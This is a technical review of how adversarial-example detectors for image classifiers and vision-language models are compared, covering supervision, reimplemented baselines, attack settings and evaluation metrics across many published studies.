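A researcher can report each detector's results with and without supervision instead of giving all detectors the same supervision. In *Attack-Agnostic Adversarial Detection*, Cheng, Hussein and colleagues (2022) did this for their detector, HEAD, and for LID and Mahalanobis features. They trained one version of each on clean images only and another on clean and attacked images, and treated the second version's performance as an upper bound.

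HEAD computes 45 numbers per image from two kinds of features. The first kind comes from the directions in which clean images vary least. If an attack adds 0.03 to a variance of 0.01 along one of these directions, the variance quadruples. The same addition would raise a variance of 10 by only 0.3%. The second kind measures how sharply the classifier's loss curves around the image and around its intermediate features. Cheng and colleagues expected attacks to change this curvature.

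Training on attacked examples improved the results for all three sets of features on CIFAR-10, and HEAD had the smallest gap between its supervised and clean-only versions. This gap estimates how much performance a defender loses by having no attacked examples. Comparing gaps favours detectors that already do very well without supervision. HEAD's clean-only AUROC was at least 99.9% on FGSM, BIM and PGD, so supervision could add at most 0.1 points on those attacks.

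A gap can also be small because the ceiling is low. Cheng and colleagues used a four-layer network for every supervised version, and a better network might have raised some of the ceilings. The clean-only result also depends on the method. Against DeepFool on CIFAR-10, Mahalanobis features reached 85.2% with a one-class SVM but only 60.3% with kernel density, so the choice between these two methods changes the gap by 25 points. Comparing a new clean-only detector with the older detectors' ceilings is therefore safer than comparing the sizes of the gaps.

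The upper bound applies only to attacks like those in training. In another experiment, Cheng and colleagues trained the supervised versions of LID and Mahalanobis on attacks against a VGG16, then tested whether they could protect the same VGG16 from images made to fool a ResNet18. On CIFAR-10, the average AUROC over eight attacks was 71.7% for supervised LID, 74.2% for supervised Mahalanobis and 91.4% for HEAD trained on clean images. Supervised Mahalanobis reached 99.1% on FGSM but only 70.2% on PGD.

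HEAD's lead here is convincing, but Cheng and colleagues didn't include a supervised HEAD in this test, so we don't know whether training on attacked examples would have hurt HEAD too. They also searched over many settings for each clean-only detector and reported the best performance. If they judged performance by AUROC on attacks, the clean-only versions had some supervision as well, though they ran the same search for all the detectors in the main comparison.

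### Separate tables for each level of supervision

The most complete design reports separate tables for detectors trained only on clean data, on one attack other than the test attack, and on the test attack itself. Readers can use the table that matches their situation. No type of detector has a built-in advantage across all three, but researchers have to build several versions of every baseline and tune each as carefully as their own detector. The test images, the attacks and the number of training examples also have to stay the same, or the tables will differ for reasons other than supervision.

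*NeuroTrace*, from April 2026, separates three tests, all of which use attacked examples. In the same-attack test, each detector trains on 800 clean and 800 attacked inputs from one attack. The other two are the tests described earlier: a multi-attack test, with one detector trained on all six attacks, and a cross-threat test between attacks that use gradients and attacks that use only outputs. The accuracies on CIFAR-10 were:

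| Test attack | Same attack | All six attacks | Other type of attack only |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 96.75% | 99.75% | 100% |
| PGD | 97.75% | 99.75% | 96.67% |
| AutoAttack version of PGD | 97.50% | 99.75% | 100% |
| Square | 98.00% | 99.75% | 98.33% |
| SPSA | 98.50% | 100% | 98.33% |
| SIA | 99.00% | 100% | 98.33% |

The last column averages 98.6%, compared with 97.9% for detectors trained on the test attack, even though its detectors never saw that attack. The cross-threat test probably used very few inputs, and its detectors may have had more training examples, since they could draw on three attacks instead of one. More examples could also explain why training on all six attacks worked best. The table therefore can't show what a defender loses by not knowing the attack.

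*Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs*, from May 2026, describes a detector for vision-language models called SAEgis. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents the model's internal activity as a long list of features with only a few active at once. The autoencoder has 32,768 features, of which 64 are active at each position in the image. The researchers trained it without attacked images, but then used 800 clean and 100 attacked images to find the 256 features that respond most strongly to attacks. SAEgis flags an image if unusually many of these features are active. The researchers set the threshold using 100 clean images, aiming for a false positive rate of 2%.

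SAEgis is therefore supervised, although the paper stresses that it needs no "additional adversarial training". Both baselines also learn from attacked images, which makes the comparison fairer than *NeuroTrace*'s comparison with CIGA. One checks whether the model's internal activity is closer to the average for clean images or for attacked ones. The other, PIP, trains an SVM on the model's attention patterns in response to an irrelevant question about the image.

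The researchers tested the detectors on the same kind of images and attack, on a different kind of image (such as medical scans after training on ordinary photographs), and on a new attack. They report average F1 scores, and for the new attack the change in F1 compared with training on that attack:

| Detector | Same images and attack | New kind of image | Change with new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
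| SAEgis, three layers | 97.3 | 94.4 | +0.1 |
| SAEgis, one layer | 93.7 | 88.4 | −36.3 |
| Average activity, three layers | 98.0 | 82.2 | +0.4 |
| Average activity, one layer | 93.0 | 75.1 | −40.9 |
| PIP | 95.0 | 79.4 | −4.7 |

With three layers, SAEgis and the average-activity baseline are almost equal on new attacks, and neither loses performance. SAEgis clearly leads only on new kinds of images, by 12.2 points. Part of that lead may come from the threshold. On the new images, the baseline still caught 99.9% of attacked images, but only 71.4% of the images it flagged were attacked, because a threshold set on one kind of clean image didn't suit another. A defender with some clean images of the new kind could reset the threshold. AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, would show how much of the difference would remain.

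The number of layers affects detection of new attacks far more than the choice between these two methods does. Comparing a three-layer SAEgis with a one-layer baseline could show a lead of about 40 points that came from the extra layers rather than from sparse autoencoders. This paper avoids that mistake by reporting one-layer and three-layer results for both methods.

However, the researchers chose the layers and the number of features in preliminary tests with FOA-Attack, then used FOA-Attack as one of the two unseen attacks in the main experiment. The other, M-Attack, is a near-copy of it. The choice of layers could matter a great deal. When SAEgis was trained on an older attack and tested against M-Attack on one set of photographs, its F1 was 50.7% with one of the chosen layers and 95.2% with another. The baseline had the same attacked examples as SAEgis but not the same tuning, because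 it used the layers the researchers had picked for SAEgis.

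## What changes when a baseline is reimplemented?

Researchers comparing a new detector with LID or the Mahalanobis detector can copy the published scores, run someone else's code, or write their own version. Two papers can therefore report very different figures for detectors with the same name, even with the same supervision.

### Copying the published numbers

Wójcik, Morawiecki and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Examples Detection and Analysis with Layer-wise Autoencoders*, propose AE-layers, a detector that trains a small autoencoder on clean data at each of several classifier layers and passes what the autoencoders produce to a final classifier. They compare it with the Mahalanobis detector, trained either on the test attack or only on FGSM. Their tables have 48 Mahalanobis figures in common with *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial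 Attacks*, and all 48 agree to the second decimal. The results of a fresh run would almost never match so closely, so they must have copied the figures.

Copying a baseline's published results has an advantage, because the people who designed a detector had the most reason to tune it well. But it only works if the test conditions match. Ma and colleagues reported LID AUROCs on CIFAR-10 of 98.9% for CW and 82.4% for FGSM. When Lee and colleagues ran LID on a ResNet for the same dataset, they got 82.2% for CW and 99.7% for FGSM. CW was the easier attack to detect in the first set of results, and FGSM was easier in the second, so copying the older figures into the newer table would have led to the wrong conclusion about both attacks.

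Wójcik and colleagues took care to use the same datasets and types of network as Lee and colleagues, read the same layers, and build their test set in the same way. Their attacked images could still differ from those of Lee and colleagues, since networks of the same type end up with different weights when trained separately.

They also added PGD, which Lee and colleagues had not tested, so for that attack they needed a new Mahalanobis run. The table shows how far AE-layers leads when both detectors train on the test attack, averaged over six classifiers:

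| Attack | Mahalanobis figures | AE-layers' average lead |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | Copied | 0.1 |
| BIM | Copied | 1.0 |
| DeepFool | Copied | 1.3 |
| CW | Copied | 4.9 |
| PGD | New run | 6.7 |

AE-layers has its largest lead on PGD, the one attack for which the Mahalanobis figures are new. On the DenseNet for CIFAR-100, the Mahalanobis detector scores 99.17% on BIM but 79.24% on PGD, although the two attacks are nearly the same. The new run may have had worse settings than the original, or this version of PGD may have been harder to detect, since AE-layers also did worse on PGD than on BIM with all six classifiers. Running the new Mahalanobis code on BIM as well would have helped to settle this, because a score of about 99% would make the code an unlikely cause of the low PGD score.

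Copied figures don't always make the new detector look better. When both detectors train only on FGSM, the Mahalanobis detector is ahead by an average of 1.3 points on BIM, DeepFool and CW.

Lee and colleagues never published a version of their detector trained only on clean images, so Wójcik and colleagues left the cells for that setting blank instead of building a reduced baseline. For that setting they ran Odds-testing, a detector that adds noise to an image and measures how the classifier's outputs change. It scored 94% to 99% on PGD but only 38% to 77% on four attacks that its designers had not tried. The high PGD scores suggest that the code was working, which makes the low scores more believable.

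### Running someone else's code

In *AdvFlow*, Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie (2020) introduce an attack that uses a model of clean images to find changes that look like natural variation. They tested it against LID, the Mahalanobis detector and ResFlow, which replaces the Mahalanobis detector's Gaussian distributions with a more flexible model. They took the LID code from Lee and colleagues rather than from Ma and colleagues. ResFlow's published code handled only out-of-distribution images, so they extended it to attacks using the Mahalanobis code.

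Reusing code avoids the mistakes of a rewrite, but it also keeps every choice the previous users made. A reader who sees "LID" in the results would naturally look up Ma and colleagues' paper, where some settings may differ. All three detectors also depend on code from one source, so a fault in that code could make them all fail together, and their agreement would look like independent confirmation.

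The usual incentives are also reversed, because a weak detector makes a new attack look stealthier. Dolatabadi and colleagues ran the same detectors on an older attack, NATTACK, which helps show whether a detector was weak to begin with. On CIFAR-10, the Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 97.95% on NATTACK and 66.85% on the new attack, AdvFlow, so the detector worked and AdvFlow mostly got past it. On SVHN, LID scored only 57.70% on NATTACK and 61.11% on AdvFlow. It barely detected either attack, so its low score on AdvFlow isn't evidence of stealth.

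Faults in shared code have caused at least one public dispute. DeepSec, a platform presented in 2019, reimplemented many attacks and defences so that researchers could compare them under the same conditions. In *A Critique of the DeepSec Platform for Security Analysis of Deep Learning Models*, published the same year, Nicholas Carlini argued that some of the implementations were wrong and made the methods look much weaker than they were. Using one platform removes many differences between papers, but it doesn't correct for methods that the platform implements badly.

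### A rerun that matched, up to a point

In *Unity is strength*, Craighero, Angaroni and colleagues (2021) reran LID and the Mahalanobis detector in Lee and colleagues' setting. They also built a detector that fits a one-class SVM to clean features at each layer, and ENAD, which combines all three detectors. A logistic regression trained on attacked images weights the scores for every detector, so even the one-class SVM detector is supervised here.

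When LID and Mahalanobis were trained on the test attack, 47 of their 48 reimplemented AUROCs were within one point of the published values, and the other was 2.1 points off. Only one matched exactly, which shows how unlikely it is that all 48 would do so by chance.

The agreement was much worse when the detectors trained only on FGSM. Of the 36 AUROCs on other attacks, 17 differed by more than a point, some of them by a lot:

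| Detector | Classifier | Test attack | Published | Rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LID | DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | BIM | 68.62% | 31.45% |
| LID | ResNet, CIFAR-100 | BIM | 55.82% | 46.06% |
| Mahalanobis | ResNet, CIFAR-10 | CW | 93.90% | 84.75% |

A likely reason is that FGSM images are so easy to detect that different regression weights work about equally well. Suppose two layers both separate FGSM images from clean ones almost perfectly, but only one of them responds to BIM. The regression can rely on either layer, and a small difference in the training images may determine which one it uses. Two versions that rely on different layers would both score 99% on FGSM, but only one would detect BIM.

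In the first row, reversing the rerun's scores turns 31.45% into 68.55%, almost exactly the published figure. The two versions may have learned much the same thing with opposite signs, though the match could be a coincidence.

Either way, the Mahalanobis detector's lead over LID in that test more than doubles, from 30 points in the published results to 67 in the rerun. Matching the published figures for a known attack is therefore a good check on the code, but it doesn't guarantee that results on unseen attacks will match.

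In their rerun, Craighero and colleagues also used far fewer LID scores than Ma and colleagues, who had used 26 on their CIFAR-10 network. They averaged each feature over the whole image and computed one score at each of four or five points in the network, either the first layer or the end of a block. Their results closely match Lee and colleagues' figures, so Lee and colleagues probably used only a few scores as well.

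### One symbol, two sizes of attack

Goibert and colleagues wrote their own versions of the baselines and ran them against their own attacks. By their reading, Lee and colleagues' code used ε as the size of each step of the iterated attack, whereas Goibert and colleagues used it as the limit on the total change.

Goibert and colleagues used 50 steps of 2ε/50, which is 0.0004 per step if ε = 0.01 and pixels range from 0 to 1. If every step moves a pixel in the same direction, the pixel has changed by 0.01 after 25 steps, and the attack clips any further change. If ε is instead the step size and nothing limits the total, 50 steps can move the pixel by 50 × 0.01 = 0.5, enough to turn mid-grey into black or white.

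T steps of size ε can change a pixel by up to T × ε, which is T times the limit that Goibert and colleagues used. With ten steps, the largest possible change would be 0.1, or ten times the limit. The actual change is usually smaller, because steps can cancel out or the attack may stop early.

This discrepancy affects only some of the attacks. FGSM takes a single step, so the two meanings of ε coincide. CW and DeepFool search for the smallest change that fools the classifier and have no ε. The discrepancy could explain why a baseline scores lower on PGD in one paper than on BIM in another, but not why it scores lower on CW.

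Larger changes to an image are usually easier to detect because they move its features further from those of clean images. Suppose a detector's scores for clean images follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and an attack raises every score by 0.5. The AUROC is then about 64%. If an attack four times as large raises every score by 2, the AUROC rises to about 92% with no change to the detector.

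Wójcik and colleagues saw this in real networks when they gradually increased the size of several attacks, up to twice the usual ε. In most of their settings, the features moved steadily away from those of clean images. On the CIFAR-10 ResNet, their clean-only detector also did better against PGD as the number of steps rose, a result they left to future work to explain.

There are exceptions, such as the uncertainty score, which rises under FGSM but falls under the stronger 50-step BIM.

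The published results give some idea of how much these differences could matter. On SVHN with a ResNet, Lee and colleagues reported AUROCs on BIM of 97.15% for Mahalanobis and 90.74% for LID. Goibert and colleagues, also training on attacked examples, got 77.2% for Mahalanobis and 83.5% for LID on PGD. Mahalanobis dropped by about 20 points and LID by about 7, which reversed their order.

A smaller perturbation might explain the whole pattern if the Mahalanobis score is more sensitive to perturbation size than LID is. This is plausible because LID ignores the overall scale of the distances to an image's neighbours. But Goibert and colleagues also changed several other things, some of which affected only one of the detectors.

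### What else Goibert and colleagues changed

| Choice | Earlier versions | Goibert and colleagues | Likely effect on the baseline's AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis pre-processing | Strength tuned | Set to zero | Slightly lower on PGD, little change on CW |
| Mahalanobis layers, small networks | None published | Last two linear layers | Unknown |
| LID minibatch | 100 images | 50 to 250 | Unknown |
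| LID neighbours | 20 or 30 | About 5 to 20 | Unknown |
| Noisy copies of clean images | Included as harmless | Not mentioned | Higher if left out |

Setting pre-processing to zero doesn't look like a serious handicap for detecting attacks, although pre-processing made a big difference for foreign images. Craighero and colleagues tried seven strengths for each combination of classifier and attack. Zero was best in 8 of 24 cases, and the best strength was never above 0.0014. For ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, the same datasets and type of network that Goibert and colleagues used, the best strength on both datasets was exactly zero for CW and 0.0005 for BIM. Craighero and colleagues' table doesn't show how much a strength of zero would have lowered AUROC in the BIM tests, but pre-processing looks like a poor explanation for a 20-point drop.

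Setting the strength to zero is also reasonable when a comparison allows only clean data, because a defender without attacked images has no obvious way to tune it.

For the ResNets, Goibert and colleagues say they used the same layers as the original detector, and they list the ends of the four blocks. Craighero and colleagues also followed the original, but they used five layers on their ResNet because they included the first convolutional layer. So the two teams tried to copy the same choice but built different detectors. The effect of this difference could be small, but nobody has isolated it.

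Lee and colleagues had not used LeNet, a small network, so there was no earlier choice of layers to copy. Goibert and colleagues gave Mahalanobis only the last two linear layers, while their own detector, PD, used every layer. Using only two layers could hurt Mahalanobis, because Lee and colleagues found that earlier layers often gave better scores. It could also help, because a one-class SVM cannot ignore layers that carry no information about the attack.

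The LID settings are the hardest to judge. Goibert and colleagues used minibatches of 250 images for the two LeNets, 150 for SVHN and 50 for CIFAR-10, and set the number of neighbours as a share of the minibatch. For SVHN this gives seven or eight neighbours out of 150, whereas Ma and colleagues used 30 out of 100. Using fewer neighbours makes the estimate noisier. With k neighbours, its typical error is roughly 1/√k of its value, or about 18% for 30 neighbours and 35% for eight. But fewer neighbours from a larger minibatch are closer to the image, which suits a measure meant to be local. Goibert and colleagues chose these values by cross-validation, so the values probably helped LID more than they hurt it in that setup.

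Ma and colleagues and Lee and colleagues included noisy copies of images in their tests and counted them as harmless. This would affect every detector's score. A detector that reacts to any disturbance would flag many of these copies, which would lower its AUROC. Goibert and colleagues describe only clean and attacked images. If they left out the noisy copies, their test was easier in this respect, yet the baselines' scores still dropped.

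### Unequal tuning

Researchers know their own detector best and usually spend the most time on it. Craighero and colleagues publish both the values they searched and the ones they chose, which makes this unusually easy to check. LID had one setting with nine candidate values, and Mahalanobis had one with seven. Their new one-class SVM had two settings per layer, for a total of eight on the DenseNet and ten on the ResNet. They searched these with Bayesian optimisation, which uses earlier results to choose what to try next.

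The search for LID may have been too narrow. It covered 10 to 90 neighbours in steps of 10, and 90 was best in 8 of the 24 cases, so a larger number might have done better in those cases. Still, the reimplemented LID came within a point of its published scores in nearly every case, so it was no worse than the version other papers had been comparing against.

A longer search can also produce a higher score by luck alone. Suppose all the candidate settings are equally good and their measured AUROCs vary by chance, with a standard deviation of one point. On average, the best of nine will look 1.5 points better than it is, and the best of 100 will look 2.5 points better. If researchers report those scores, the detector with the longer search gets an average advantage of one point by chance. Craighero and colleagues avoided this by choosing settings on one set of images and reporting results on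 another. A detector can still benefit from having more settings to adjust, but that improvement is real.

Before fitting the SVM, Craighero and colleagues rescaled the features to vary equally in every direction, which mattered more than most of these searches could. In a test on CW with the CIFAR-10 DenseNet, the rescaling raised the SVM's AUROC from 82.56% to 90.24%. Mahalanobis scored 87.42% in the same test, so the SVM beat it only with the rescaling. Someone who skipped this step when using a one-class SVM as a baseline could easily outperform it.

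Preparation steps still cause confusion in current work. *A Unified Detection Framework for AI-Related Content and Artifacts* takes its idea from Lee and colleagues, but it first shrinks the features with a random projection and then estimates a separate, outlier-resistant covariance for each class. A Mahalanobis baseline with the same projection would show what the new estimate adds, while one without it would be closer to Lee and colleagues' published detector. A paper that reports a single "Mahalanobis" row needs to say which of the two it ran.

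### Reproduce first, then change one thing at a time

The best protection against a faulty baseline is to get the published result before changing anything. For the SVHN comparison, that could work as follows:

1. Run both baselines on BIM with the ResNet, attack settings and regression that Lee and colleagues used. The targets are 97.15% for Mahalanobis and 90.74% for LID. Craighero and colleagues got 97.16% and 90.78%, so a close match is a realistic goal.
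2. If the scores are several points off, find out why before going on.
3. Limit the total change to ε, and record both scores again.
4. Turn off the Mahalanobis pre-processing. Then change LID's minibatch and number of neighbours.
5. Replace the regression with an SVM that still trains on attacked examples.
6. Take the attacked examples away.
7. Run the new detector on the same images at every stage where the attack or the supervision changes.

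Each stage measures the effect of one decision. If the Mahalanobis detector's score fell from 97% to 80% at stage 3, the size of the attack would explain most of the gap between the two papers. If the score fell at stage 5 instead, the SVM would be the likely cause.

The costs can depend on the order, though. Suppose a baseline produced these AUROCs:

| | Large attack | Small attack |
|---|---|---|
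| With attacked examples | 97% | 88% |
| Clean examples only | 94% | 78% |

The baseline loses 19 points in total. Shrinking the attack first lowers its score by nine points, and removing supervision then lowers it by ten. In the other order, removing supervision lowers the score by three points and shrinking the attack lowers it by 16. Both orders are valid, but supervision matters more in this example when the attack is hard to see, so a single figure for the effect of removing supervision would be misleading.

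Goibert and colleagues measured that drop at about six points for both baselines when the total change was limited to ε = 0.01. This fills in the right-hand column of such a table for their setup. Filling in the left-hand column would take two more runs per detector and would show whether supervision matters as much against the larger attacks in the older papers.

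## Which attacks and error measures make two detectors comparable?

Two teams can run the same detector code against the same attack and still report different scores because they count different images. Papers often describe the choices about which images to count in a single sentence, yet any of these choices can change a score by more than the gain reported for a new detector.

### What goes into the test set

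Most attacks fail on some images. Aldahdooh and colleagues count only attacked images that fool the classifier, and each test in *Learning to Verify* uses 1,000 successful attacks. But the accuracy in *SpaNN* covers both successful and unsuccessful attacks.

Suppose an attack alters 100 images and fools the classifier on 60. A detector flags 54 of those 60 and 10 of the other 40. Its TPR is 90% if researchers drop the failed attacks and 64% if they keep them. A second detector, which reacts to any added noise, might also flag 54 of the 60 but 38 of the other 40. Its TPR would be 90% without the failed attacks and 92% with them. Dropping failed attacks can therefore raise one detector's TPR and lower another's.

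The choice matters most for weak attacks. In Aldahdooh and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, the classifier still labelled 43.45% of images correctly after the mildest PGD attack, whereas the L∞ version with ε = 8 almost always succeeded.

Classifiers also get some clean images wrong without any attack, and Ma and colleagues removed these images before testing. Suppose a classifier misclassifies 100 of 1,000 clean images, and a detector flags 30 of those 100 and 27 of the other 900. The FPR is 3% without the misclassified images and 5.7% with them. A deployed system will receive such images too, so the second figure is closer to what its users would see. But flagging a misclassified image may do more good than harm. End-to-end accuracy, one of the measures in *Provable Adversarial Detection*, counts a clean image as a success only if the classifier labels it correctly and the detector lets it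 through.

Counting noisy copies as clean, as Ma and colleagues did, can reverse the ranking of two detectors. With equal numbers of normal and noisy images, the AUROC is the average of two AUROCs, one against normal images and one against noisy ones. Suppose detector A scores 96% against normal images and 60% against noisy ones, while detector B scores 88% and 84%. A leads by 8 points on a test without noisy images, but when they are included, A averages 78% and B 86%.

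The ratio of clean to attacked images affects precision and F1, but it doesn't affect TPR, FPR or AUROC, apart from chance variation. A detector with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5% has an F1 of 92% on a test set where half the images are attacked, like the one in *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs*. With nine clean images for every attacked one, the same detector has an F1 of 77%.

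### Eight detectors on four datasets

Aldahdooh and colleagues fixed many of these choices by running eight detectors on the same classifiers and attacks. Most of the detectors have come up already. The new ones are:

- NSS (natural scene statistics), which summarises an image's pixels in 18 numbers and trains an SVM on clean and PGD-attacked images.
- NIC, which uses one-class SVMs to learn what normal activity looks like in each layer and between neighbouring layers.
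- SFAD, the researchers' own detector, which combines several tests of how confident a set of extra classifiers is.

The table gives the average detection rate for white-box attacks, with the average FPR in brackets, both as percentages. These attacks use the classifier's gradients or other internal details.

| Detector | Listed as | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
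| KD+BU | Supervised | 53.0 (2.3) | 46.3 (3.9) | 48.7 (8.6) | 30.6 (1.9) |
| LID | Supervised | 76.1 (1.2) | 67.1 (10.0) | 58.5 (10.8) | 45.9 (8.1) |
| NSS | Supervised | 77.2 (0.0) | 47.9 (6.6) | 54.2 (0.5) | 44.8 (21.9) |
| Feature Squeezing | Unsupervised | 94.6 (5.3) | 43.9 (5.1) | 35.1 (5.1) | 28.6 (5.3) |
| MagNet | Unsupervised | 78.7 (0.2) | 10.1 (0.8) | 40.4 (0.5) | 1.2 (0.9) |
| Deep Neural Rejection | Unsupervised | 67.2 (10.0) | 27.2 (10.0) | 34.5 (10.0) | Not tested |
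| SFAD | Unsupervised | 90.0 (10.8) | 51.7 (10.9) | 49.8 (11.0) | 35.5 (16.4) |
| NIC | Unsupervised | 99.8 (10.1) | 78.7 (10.1) | 85.7 (10.0) | 100 (10.1) |

Aldahdooh and colleagues conclude that supervised detectors generally perform better, but only against known attacks, and they recommend working on unsupervised ones. The claim that supervised detectors generally perform better fits their table poorly. NIC, which trains only on clean images, has the highest detection rate on all four datasets. Averaged by group, the supervised detectors lead on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, trail by 17 points on MNIST and are about level on Tiny-ImageNet.

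NIC detected 100% of the Tiny-ImageNet images from all 17 white-box attacks and from four black-box attacks, which need only the classifier's outputs. This result should be checked, because NIC missed more than half of the images from one of the FGSM attacks on CIFAR-10, an easier dataset. Perhaps the clean and attacked Tiny-ImageNet images were processed slightly differently, and NIC detected that difference.

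Aldahdooh and colleagues also trained the three supervised detectors differently, using the attack in each test for LID and KD+BU but PGD alone for NSS. A test with images made on a similar but separate network shows how much LID relied on training with the test attack. On CIFAR-10, LID's average detection rate fell from 67.1% to 30.4%, while Feature Squeezing's stayed at about 44%. Against L∞ PGD with ε = 8, LID's rate fell from 94.4% to 2.8%. These results support their recommendation better than the white-box averages do.

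The tables list LID as supervised, but the discussion of supervised and unsupervised detectors gives LID and SFAD as examples of unsupervised models that learn what normal images look like. The tables are right, because LID was trained on attacked images in all these tests.

### What an average rewards

The ranking also depends on how researchers average over attacks. On CIFAR-10, NIC beats SFAD by 27 points on white-box attacks, but SFAD beats NIC by 35 points on black-box attacks. Their false positive rates differ by less than a point. NIC leads 74.9% to 59.2% when all 22 attacks have equal weight, but SFAD leads 72.4% to 68.4% when the two types of attack have equal weight.

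Weighting every attack equally favours detectors that handle BIM and PGD well, because ten of the 18 white-box tests on CIFAR-10 use one of these attacks, with different norms and budgets. Adding three more PGD settings would favour whichever detector handles PGD best.

Some of the zeros in an average may also come from the threshold rather than the detector's scores. On Tiny-ImageNet, KD+BU has a detection rate of 0% and an FPR of 0% for seven of the 17 white-box attacks, so it flagged nothing. Its logistic regression would normally flag an image when the estimated probability of an attack passes 50%. Aldahdooh and colleagues trained it on noisy copies as well as clean images, so harmless images outnumbered attacked ones by about two to one. If the scores only weakly separate the two groups, every estimate can stay below 50%. The same scores with a threshold set at 5% FPR might have caught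 some attacks.

### Counting a success only if every attack is caught

Averaging a detector's results across attacks can hide an attack that always evades it. In *MEAD*, Granese, Picot and colleagues (2022) proposed a stricter test, in which the researcher attacks each image in many ways and discards the attempts that don't fool the classifier. The detector gets credit for that image only if it flags all the remaining versions. Each clean image still counts once, as either a false alarm or a correct pass.

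Granese and colleagues grouped the attacks by norm and budget, and varied the quantity each attack increases. FGSM, BIM and PGD normally increase the cross-entropy loss, which pushes the classifier away from the correct label. They added three alternatives. Two of them, the Kullback-Leibler divergence and the Fisher-Rao distance, measure how far the class probabilities have moved from those for the clean image. The third, Gini impurity, is highest when the classifier spreads its probability over many classes, so increasing it moves images towards the boundary between classes instead of across it.

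The choice of objective can reverse a ranking even when the algorithm, norm and budgets stay the same. For L1 versions of PGD on CIFAR-10, the average AUROCs were:

| Detector | Cross-entropy | Gini impurity |
|---|---|---|
| Feature Squeezing | 92.8% | 73.5% |
| LID | 69.6% | 88.9% |

Feature Squeezing leads by 23 points in one column and trails by 15 in the other. If a paper describes its attack only as "PGD, L1", readers can't be sure which column applies, although cross-entropy is the usual loss.

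Granese and colleagues also tested transfer between attack objectives on an artificial two-class dataset. An SVM trained to detect cross-entropy attacks had an accuracy of 71% on those attacks and 62% on Gini attacks. One trained on Gini attacks had an accuracy of 87% on those attacks and 63% on cross-entropy attacks.

For the main experiment, they trained LID, KD+BU and NSS once each on L∞ PGD with ε = 0.03125, about 8 on the 0–255 scale, and used the same three detectors against every attack. Feature Squeezing and MagNet needed only clean images. The first column of AUROCs below averages the published results for cross-entropy attacks, and the second gives the results when the detector has to catch every attack:

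| Detector on CIFAR-10 | Training | Cross-entropy only | Every attack caught | Every attack caught, without rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSS | PGD | 75.4% | 71.8% | 66.2% |
| Feature Squeezing | Clean images | 79.0% | 66.4% | 67.6% |
| MagNet | Clean images | 65.3% | 64.6% | 59.5% |
| LID | PGD | 76.8% | 64.0% | 56.0% |
| KD+BU | PGD | 68.0% | 53.0% | 48.9% |

Under the strict rule, the supervised detectors average 62.9% and the unsupervised ones 65.5%. Granese and colleagues conclude that knowing one attack doesn't help enough against others. The strict rule doesn't seem to be the main reason the unsupervised detectors do better, because Feature Squeezing already leads in the first column. In Aldahdooh and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results, LID did much better than Feature Squeezing, but it was trained on the same attack it was tested on. Here it was trained on PGD examples, whatever the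 test attack.

The last column comes from a recalculation. The published average gives equal weight to four groups of attacks: L1, L2, L∞ and a group containing only one attack, which rotates and shifts the image. NSS does very well on that attack, with an AUROC of 88.5%. Averaging only the other three groups moves Feature Squeezing from second place, 5.4 points behind, to first place, 1.4 points ahead. The top ranking in this worst-case test therefore depends on one attack, because the test still averages results across groups.

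The order changes again on MNIST, where MagNet has the highest average at 93.4%, followed by NSS at 90.7%, LID at 85.4%, Feature Squeezing at 72.8% and KD+BU at 51.5%.

### The number of attacks changes the score

A detector's detection rates for individual attacks don't determine how often it catches every attack on the same image. Suppose it catches each of four attacks on 90% of images. If it misses the same images every time, it catches all four attacks on 90% of images. If its misses are independent, it catches all four on 0.9⁴ = 66%. With nine attacks and independent misses, it catches all nine on 39%.

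With the largest L1 budget, Granese and colleagues tried four attacks per image, and 2.8 succeeded on average. For L∞ they tried 12 or 13, and between 8 and 10 succeeded. They note that this difference partly explains why detectors do worse on L∞, so we can't tell from their results whether individual L∞ attacks are harder to detect.

The rule also lowers the AUROC expected by chance. A comparison with a clean image counts as correct only if the detector scores all the attacked versions higher than the clean image. If the detector assigns scores at random and there are four attacked versions, the clean image has the lowest of the five scores one time in five, so the AUROC is 20% instead of 50%. With nine versions, it is 10%. Versions of the same image usually get similar scores, so the real chance level is somewhere between these figures and 50%.

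KD+BU had an AUROC of 29.2% against L∞ attacks with ε = 0.03125. About eight attacks per image succeeded, so even an uninformative score could have an AUROC that low. Reversing the score might therefore not help, even though in an ordinary test such a low AUROC would suggest that the score ranks clean and adversarial images in the wrong order.

The strict rule occasionally raises a detector's score. Suppose the cross-entropy attack fails on an image, but the other three objectives succeed and the detector catches all three. The image counts as a success for the detector under the strict rule but doesn't appear in the cross-entropy results. Two columns in the same table can therefore cover different images, as Granese and colleagues point out.

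A strict rule makes sense if an attacker can submit many versions of an image and needs only one to get through. It makes less sense if the attacker has a single attempt. None of these attacks is adapted to the detector, either. Reporting the detection rate for each attack, along with the number of successful attacks per image, would let readers work out how much of a low score comes from the number of attacks included.

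### Detection rates need the same false positive rate

A higher detection rate may come only from a looser threshold. Three detectors in Aldahdooh and colleagues' benchmark make this easy to see. Against an L2 version of PGD with ε = 0.5 on CIFAR-10, they found:

| Detector | Attacked images flagged | Clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|
| MagNet | 0.70% | 0.77% |
| Deep Neural Rejection | 10.65% | 10.01% |
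| SFAD | 10.95% | 10.90% |

All three detectors flag attacked images about as often as clean ones, so at these thresholds none does better than picking images at random. The first column alone would make SFAD look more than 15 times as good as MagNet.

Comparing two working detectors by their detection rates can rank them wrongly if the rates were measured at different false positive rates (FPRs). Suppose detector A catches 80% of attacks at an FPR of 1%, and detector B catches 90% at 10%. If the scores for clean and attacked images follow bell curves of equal width, A would catch 97% at B's FPR, and B would catch only 59% at A's. A is then better at both FPRs, despite its lower reported detection rate. We can safely rank two operating points only when one has a detection rate at least as high as the other's and an FPR at least as low.

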